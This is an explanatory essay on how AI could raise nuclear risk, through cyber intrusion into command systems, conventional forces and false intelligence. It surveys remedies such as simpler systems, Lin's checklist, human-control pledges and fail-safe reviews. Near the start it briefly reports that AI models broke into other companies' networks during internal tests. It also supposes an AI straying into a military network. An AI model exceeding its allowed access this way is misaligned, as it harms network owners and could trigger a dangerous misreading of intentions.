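AI might also help an intruder get into these systems. Boulanin and colleagues thought states could use it to develop cyber weapons that would disrupt an enemy's nuclear command before a launch. They were particularly concerned about North Korea, which already had an extensive hacking programme. AI could help its hackers find unknown flaws in American and South Korean computers, and one such flaw might compromise NC3.

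Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both since disclosed that their models unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during routine internal tests.

These were corporate networks. Even an AI that is very good at finding flaws needs a route to the system, and the older, hardwired parts of NC3 have few. Skill at finding flaws will matter more as the Pentagon moves NC3 onto internet-style networks, and it may already matter in attacks on the companies that supply the chips and code.

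The break-ins also suggest a new way for a government to misjudge an intrusion. If an AI strayed into a military network during a test or an unrelated task, the victim might blame the right country but misread its intentions. Officials in that country could truthfully say that nobody had ordered an attack, but they would have trouble proving it in a crisis.

Defenders can use AI too. SIPRI's team listed protecting nuclear command against cyber attack as one of AI's benefits, and even North Korean researchers have studied how neural networks could detect intruders. A defender who finds a flaw first can fix it, though GAO's review showed that weapons programmes sometimes leave known flaws unfixed.

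In a crisis, faster repairs could also add to the pressure Gartzke and Lindsay describe to use a secret cyber weapon while it still works.

### AI in conventional forces

AI can raise nuclear risk without being part of any nuclear system. Lin gives the example of submarines, which can retaliate after a nuclear attack because they are small and hidden in large oceans. If an enemy could find them by combining AI with better sensors, it might be more tempted to try a disarming first strike.

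Boulanin and colleagues report that naval specialists are very sceptical that drones could find submarines in the open sea. Seawater muffles and distorts the signals that sensors need, and putting enough drones in the right places would be difficult. Drones could more plausibly watch the narrow passages that submarines use to reach the open sea. That would worry countries with few missile submarines, such as China, France, India and Britain. Chernavskikh and Palayer similarly expect technologically advanced states to keep their ability to retaliate for the near term, while the smaller forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable.

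Fear of AI could do harm long before the technology works. Governments can't tell what an enemy's software can do as easily as they can count its submarines. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that a state that feared for its deterrent might build more weapons, drop a promise not to use them first, put them on higher alert or automate their launch. Some workshop participants doubted that AI alone would frighten a state into raising its alert level. AI is more likely to add to existing fears. Chernavskikh and Palayer think China's nuclear build-up is probably due in part to worry about advanced American conventional weapons, which they expect to become increasingly autonomous.

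Singer considers this arms race one of the three real dangers of AI, along with miscalculation and speed. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads to America's 3,700, but Singer doubts any leader would accept such a gap in AI, because policymakers tend to believe the winner will take everything. That belief can be dangerous even if it is false. In the 1950s, Americans thought they had fallen far behind the Soviet Union in bombers and then in missiles. They were wrong both times, but he says the two scares contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

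Lin also imagines a military that lets an AI decide when to use non-nuclear weapons against satellites. If those satellites guided the enemy's conventional weapons but also served its nuclear forces, the attack would resemble Acton's satellite scenario, except that an AI would start it. A human commander could make the same mistake, but would at least have a chance to ask what else the satellites do.

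Chernavskikh and Palayer note that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to hit Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is some evidence against the most alarming predictions about such attacks. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had little reason to think it was preparing a nuclear attack. The same strikes by the United States would have frightened them much more. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine also lists drone strikes among the aerospace attacks that might lead Russia to use nuclear weapons.

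AI has reached the battlefield faster than SIPRI's team expected. In 2020 they thought the latest advances would take many years, if not decades, to become military capabilities. By 2026 the United States and Israel were using AI to analyse potential targets in their war with Iran, and American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, according to Singer. When a war moves this fast, commanders have less time to notice that a conventional attack might threaten a rival's nuclear forces.

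Singer also worries about hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences. He says they could cut a leader's decision time from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. That may overstate the loss for the United States, whose infrared satellites should still detect the launch. But radar confirmation would come later, and leaders might not know the target until near the end. Any lost time would matter, because people under stress tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and had time to reject them.

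### False reports and accurate ones

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military began planning to act on an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), a CNN story based on unnamed sources. The report was false. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce it, Biddle writes in his account of CNN's reporting. Officials discovered the error shortly before forces were due to board the ship, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

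A false report written with AI set a military operation in motion against a nuclear-armed country. Biddle's headline claim that AI almost started a war between the United States and China goes too far, because people caught the mistake and boarding a ship is still some way from war. No nuclear system was involved, so a rule that kept AI out of NC3 would not have prevented the incident.

Chernavskikh and Palayer warned that AI that helps military officials interpret information may fail when it has to infer what an enemy intends, though they think it can do well on physical questions, such as where a missile will land. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises a similar concern that AI in the conventional sensors and other systems that supply information to nuclear decision-makers may give them false confidence in what they are told.

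Leaders may also stop believing things that are true. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said that hostile groups with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' trust in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). In a nuclear crisis, doubting a genuine message of reassurance could be as dangerous as believing a fake threat.

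Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that better information would not solve the whole problem. Paul Slovic is a psychologist known for his work on psychic numbing, the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. The article describes a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered an imaginary ground war with Iran. In the scenario, the United States could win the ground war, but a nuclear strike on a major city would end it sooner and save American troops. Among participants told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war, compared with 27.6% of a different group told it would kill 2 million.

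The researchers then showed people both nuclear options together. Support for killing 2 million fell to 5.1%, but support for using nuclear weapons at all rose to 40%, because the smaller strike now looked moderate. All the information was accurate. Slovic and Lin think AI would make such failures of judgement more likely by producing warnings, images and reports faster than people can absorb them. In one of their examples, an AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official has to guess why.

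The experiment did not involve AI, so that part of their argument remains untested. The respondents weren't officials, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But the experiment suggests that whoever draws up the list of options has considerable influence over the choice. If a military used AI to draft that list, the AI could push a president towards nuclear use without recommending it or getting any facts wrong.

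Slovic, Lin and Singer all expect people to remain in charge, and worry that AI will lead those people to decide badly. Singer, however, does not expect militaries to use AI much in nuclear command, because nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. That is reasonable for targeting but doesn't apply to early warning, where there is too much data and too little time. Lin's training-tape example shows how AI could go wrong in early warning even if no government gave it control of a weapon.

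## What would lower the risk, and what do the authors disagree about?

Most of Lin's remedies are unrelated to AI. He argues that complexity and extra connections make modern systems easy to attack, so nearly all his proposals would require the military to give up something it wants.

### Simpler systems and more time

In *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, Lin proposes that designers first work out the smallest set of functions that nuclear operations can't do without. For NC3, this would cover the most important parts of what officials call the "thin line", the links that must connect the president with senior commanders in any conditions, including nuclear war. Engineers would build a fairly simple system to perform these functions and add others later. They could also build an independent backup with the same core functions, in case hackers compromised the main system.

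Simpler systems would be less flexible. Bomber crews, for example, might not be able to report what they saw on their way or receive new targets in flight. Lin would keep some features that add complexity, such as the sensors that stop a warhead exploding until it has gone through the physical conditions of a real delivery. Designers would have to make dozens or hundreds of these choices. Users rarely give up a function for the sake of security, so he wants civilian officials in the Pentagon and Congress to make sure users face the trade-offs honestly.

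He would also integrate nuclear and conventional systems less, and put nuclear needs first on any network they share. He doubts this will happen while the armed services control the money for new NC3 equipment, because most of their operations are non-nuclear. He would therefore let Strategic Command fund what its nuclear mission needs. Less integration would sacrifice some of its savings and other benefits.

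In a December 2021 talk, Lin added that war planners should have to write impact statements on whether an enemy might mistake a conventional attack for an attack on its nuclear forces. This would take little work and would address Acton's main worry, but it only helps if the planners know what else a target does.

Operators generally don't know how secure their systems are, so Lin wants every operator to work as if an enemy had already broken in. He admits that this would be inconvenient, reduce productivity and seem unnecessary. It would probably also be hard to sustain, given that GAO's testers found staff ignoring an intrusion alarm because it was always red. Lin also wants people to keep the ability to do essential jobs by hand. For example, planners who use a database to arrange in-flight refuelling for bombers should be able to manage without it, so that they can check the computer's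 answer and take over if it fails. Engineers have to design systems with this in mind, and they haven't always done so.

Lin would run new NC3 equipment alongside the old for years and compare the results. He thinks this is worth the extra people and money. But the comparison only works for jobs that both systems do, so it can't test the new functions, which create much of the complexity he worries about.

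Lin's most far-reaching suggestion is to give leaders more time. If the United States gave up launch on warning, officials could wait for more data and have technicians examine a suspect system before the president decided anything. Lin concedes that this would make deterrence somewhat less credible. Removing the silo-based missiles would also remove the main reason to hurry. He argues that the less likely a real attack on the silos becomes, the more the risk of a cyber failure matters by comparison. That seems right, but nobody can measure either risk well, and Lin doesn't pursue the argument. In his 2025 article on AI, he says the question of scrapping the missiles is beyond its scope. The Pentagon is still trying to replace them with Sentinel.

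### Threatening a nuclear response

In 2018 the first Trump administration tried to deter attacks on NC3. Its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out US nuclear policy, repeated a line from 2010 that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", but it added two sentences saying that these could include non-nuclear attacks on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces, or command and warning systems. An analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, called the addition unprecedented. The National Security Archive (2018), which posted both the leaked draft and the final text, found that the draft linked a cyber attack on NC3 to nuclear retaliation more plainly than the final text did.

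Lin (2018) was less surprised by a New York Times report that the draft would allow a nuclear response to a crippling cyber attack on American infrastructure. In *Anything New Under the Sun?*, a post of 19 January on the national security site Lawfare, he pointed out that the military's 2004 strategy had already given nuclear weapons a role in deterring "weapons of mass destruction or effect", and had counted cyber attacks on commercial computer systems among them. The Obama administration deliberately avoided this connection but never ruled out a nuclear response. In his view, the Obama and Trump administrations differed in what they would regard as extreme circumstances, so people should ask how far they trusted the officials making that judgement.

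Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, published on 5 February after the final text came out, called the explicit threat over command and warning systems a significant and unwelcome departure. He believed no earlier administration had made such a threat. This doesn't really contradict Lin, who was writing about cyber attacks on infrastructure in general.

Acton accepts that the threat would have some logic if these systems served only nuclear forces, because an enemy would then have little reason to attack them except to prepare for nuclear war. But many also serve conventional forces, as the satellites in his scenario do, and an attack on those satellites would almost certainly kill nobody. A nuclear response could start a war that killed tens or even hundreds of millions of people. Acton thinks Russia and China might reasonably assume that no president would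 respond that way, and attack anyway. The president would then have to start a nuclear war or show that an American nuclear threat had been empty.

George Perkovich made a broader objection in a 2018 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. He argued that if the United States justifies using nuclear weapons first against cyber attacks, other countries will lower their own thresholds for using them too. He added that a country with superior conventional and cyber forces should want the threshold to be high.

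Acton's alternative is to make the warning system harder to disable. Once it retired older equipment, he wrote, the United States would depend on six satellites to detect an attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces, with a handful of backups. He proposes putting perhaps 20 or 30 small sensors on satellites that do other jobs, including civilian satellites. The United States used a similar arrangement for military communications during the Cold War. The small sensors would be less capable than a few sophisticated satellites, but an enemy would have to destroy many more of them.

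Acton's plan differs from Lin's advice to reduce sharing. Acton considered separating nuclear from conventional systems but doubted it would work. Two complete systems would cost too much, and if a missile can carry either kind of warhead, a warning system can't be purely nuclear because nobody can tell which kind is coming. But his plan would create the dispersed, entangled network that Schneider associates with accidental use, and it would add owners, suppliers and connections, which concern Lin. Acton's plan is probably better against missiles and lasers, while Lin's looks better against hackers.

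The Biden administration's 2022 review dropped the list of examples but still allowed for a nuclear response to a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks. Such policies are deliberately vague, and Lin's point still applies because the president at the time decides which circumstances are extreme.

### Starting with what each country can do alone

Acton also wrote a policy brief with two Chinese colleagues at Carnegie, Li Bin and Tong Zhao, titled *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (September 2018). They concluded that relations were so poor that only unilateral steps were realistic. They wanted China, Russia and the United States each to study the risks and benefits of entanglement, probably in secret, and to brief the leaders who would decide in a crisis. A leader who knows how easily each side could misread the other may hesitate before assuming the worst. Governments could also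 take these risks into account when they buy equipment and plan wars.

Talks would come next, at first only to learn how the other side sees the danger. Acton and colleagues suggested starting with advanced conventional weapons, the survival of command and warning satellites, and the effects of cyber weapons on NC3. They also listed agreements that governments could prepare in case relations improved:

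- Russia and the United States could count long-range gliding missiles under a successor to New START, the treaty that then limited their strategic weapons.
- Either country could promise to notify and explain before it massed ships or aircraft carrying cruise missiles within range of the other's strategic targets.
- Both could stop testing and deploying weapons designed specifically to attack satellites. Missile defences that can also hit satellites would remain, but Acton and colleagues think the specialised weapons may be a much greater threat to the most important satellites, which orbit very high up.
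- China and the United States could share more about their plans for hypersonic weapons, or issue a joint statement on the danger of non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems.

The obstacles differ by country. China may want to keep its nuclear and conventional forces entangled because this discourages American attacks on its conventional missiles, and separating them would be difficult for the organisation that runs both. Russia would struggle with the cost. Experts in both countries generally don't consider inadvertent escalation a serious risk, and Acton and colleagues argue that this belief makes such escalation more likely, because leaders who hold it take fewer precautions and are quicker to see an ambiguous event as deliberate. American officials are more willing to acknowledge the risk, but there was little sign that they had acted on it.

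### Lin's checklist for AI

Lin's 2025 article offers five principles for AI in the nuclear enterprise. First, people should remain the most important part of nuclear command. Lin prefers the phrase "meaningful human control" to "in the loop" because it makes governments think about what the human is supposed to do. Second, governments should judge AI together with the forces it serves, since a bad warning is more dangerous to a country that plans to launch on warning. Third, they shouldn't count on international agreements to limit AI, but, fourth, they can limit their own use of it. Fifth, AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for example by flagging signs that someone with access to nuclear weapons has become unreliable, or by recognising people from the way they walk.

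For the fourth principle, Lin provides a checklist. An application is less risky the more of these conditions it meets:

1. The stakes are low. Predicting which parts will fail is a good place to gain experience, and recommending a course of action in a war is not.
2. Businesses are using AI for something similar, so the military can learn from their experience and borrow their measures of success.
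3. People have time to review the output. They do if AI helps to choose targets in advance, but not if it chooses them in real time.
4. People can check the output against the facts. This rules out judgements about what an enemy intends.
5. Users can separate the AI from the rest of the system and carry on without it.
6. Somebody can prevent the worst consequences of a failure. Lin's example is a way to disable a missile launched by mistake that doesn't depend on the AI, though he stresses that he isn't suggesting AI should launch missiles.

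Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides from that autumn, applied the checklist to the five functions of nuclear command:

| Condition | Force management | Planning | Situation monitoring | Force direction | Decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Similar commercial use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but |
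| Time for review | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Facts to check against | Yes | Sometimes | Usually | Yes | No |
| Separable | Yes | Sometimes | Depends | No | No |
| Worst failure preventable | Yes | Yes | Depends | No | No |
| Lin's total | 6 | 5 | About 4 | 2 | 1 |

The ranking looks sensible, but Lin calls it a "strawman" and says the checklist is a starting point for discussion. One problem is that the totals give every condition the same weight, although Lin writes that there is no common scale for comparing them. Force direction gets two points, one for similar commercial uses and one for having facts to check against. Neither would do much to offset the harm if an AI sent out a false launch order that nobody could stop.

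Each column also covers very different jobs. Lin gives situation monitoring a "yes" for time to review and a "usually" for facts to check against. Those ratings are reasonable when analysts are watching a rival's bases over several weeks, but wrong for a missile warning, which leaves too little time to review it or check the facts. The 1979 false alarm, caused by a training tape that Lin thinks would have fooled an AI, happened in a function that scores about four out of six.

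Lin therefore wants governments to assess AI one function at a time. He expects many uses to be harmless or helpful and a few to be potentially catastrophic, while others are not understood well enough to classify. He says senior policymakers should decide many of these questions, but AI is more likely to enter through individual programmes, whose managers see the risks very differently.

### Can countries agree on limits they can't check?

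Lin and SIPRI's team disagree most about international agreements. During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but AI is developed indoors, mostly by civilian companies. Lin argues that inspectors would learn little without seeing the code actually running on a computer, and that a determined cheat could easily disguise its purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Countries would also give up useful technology without knowing whether their rivals had too. Lin adds in his slides that Russian and Western experts mean different things by AI.

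Boulanin and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that verification "would be a problem", because inspectors would need to read the code of a nuclear command system and no government is likely to let them. Participants in their workshops generally thought a treaty was premature. But all of the participants were uncomfortable with fully automating nuclear command, and SIPRI's team thinks governments might agree to ban it even without inspections. Their precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no verification system. This isn't very encouraging, since the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme.

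Still, the two positions are closer than they look. Lin worries mainly about AI that threatens another country's forces, such as a better way to find submarines. A country that cheated on a ban on such AI could gain a large military advantage. But most governments already have good reasons not to automate their own launch decisions, and a secret automatic system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. A promise not to automate those decisions might therefore hold without inspections, except perhaps in a country that fears losing its leaders in a first strike.

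Lin also suggests in his slides that governments could share concerns, learn from each other and promise in principle to keep people in charge. They could also ban weapons that shorten warning times, such as anti-satellite weapons and submarine-launched missiles that fly on unusually low, fast paths. Leaders with more time would feel less pressure to rely on AI, and weapons tests are much easier to observe than software.

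Most of what Boulanin and colleagues recommend doesn't need a treaty either. They want governments to build a shared understanding of the risks, be more open about military AI, work together on safety problems and eventually discuss limits. To be more open, governments could publish their policies on military AI, name an official whom other countries can contact about it, and give notice of exercises that might look threatening. Rivals could also fund joint research on testing machine learning, since none of them benefits if another's warning system fails.

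Their technical advice is more specific. Warning systems should stay separate from launch systems, with people as the only link between them. Militaries should use several types of sensor and train the algorithms that interpret their readings on different data, which makes a shared mistake less likely. Trained analysts should verify the results. Until there is a reliable way to test machine learning, governments should keep it out of the most critical systems, above all nuclear command and control.

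SIPRI's team would also like every nuclear-armed state to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and Russia and the United States to take their missiles off high alert. Some Russian and American participants opposed a no-first-use promise, and the team admitted that neither step was likely.

### The promises so far

The United States said in its 2022 review that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly stressed the need for humans, rather than AI, to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was important because China joined it, but it covered only the decision itself. The American policy also covers the information behind the decision, though it does not specify how much of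 the work people must do themselves.

In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress made a related principle US policy by declaring that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. This provision doesn't set detailed rules, and like the Biden-Xi statement it does little to settle how far AI may shape what the president sees.

These promises don't cover other AI that could cause a nuclear crisis. Lin notes in his slides that no such commitment covers attacks on satellites. In 2008 an American cruiser shot down a satellite with a missile-defence interceptor, after engineers changed its software and added instruments. The manufacturer is now adding AI to that class of defence system, and Lin can imagine China mistaking an ordinary launch for an attack on its satellites.

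In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a June interview, Scharre and Depp (2026) called the Biden-Xi statement a valuable first step and said progress since 2024 had been modest. They said the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI less priority than planning, intelligence and office work, although it was still making some progress on AI for NC3 cybersecurity. That leaves some time to set rules, but the intelligence and planning tools can also influence a nuclear decision.

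Governments don't seem to be using the time well. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, a September 2026 editorial in Arms Control Today, Daryl Kimball complained that there were still no agreed definitions of human control or ways to enforce it, and that nuclear-armed states had held no sustained talks on putting it into practice. He called for a formal, ideally binding, commitment and for technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Lin would presumably ask how a state could check that a rival had installed them.

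A fail-safe review avoids that problem because a country carries it out on its own systems. It is a periodic, independent examination of how well nuclear and related systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Congress ordered one in the defence act for 2022. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, urged every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that account for AI. Its author, Isabelle Williams, argues that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, such as that engineers can test a technology adequately and that it will behave as designed. She also thinks that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI.

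This is probably the most practical proposal for AI, since it requires no trust between rivals and could cover the intelligence and planning tools that promises about launch decisions leave out. Lin's checklist would give reviewers a place to start. But the findings would mostly be secret, so they would do little to reassure other countries. Reviewers also couldn't easily discover how a rival would interpret a failed satellite or a piece of stray code, so governments would still need the talks that Acton and colleagues proposed in 2018.
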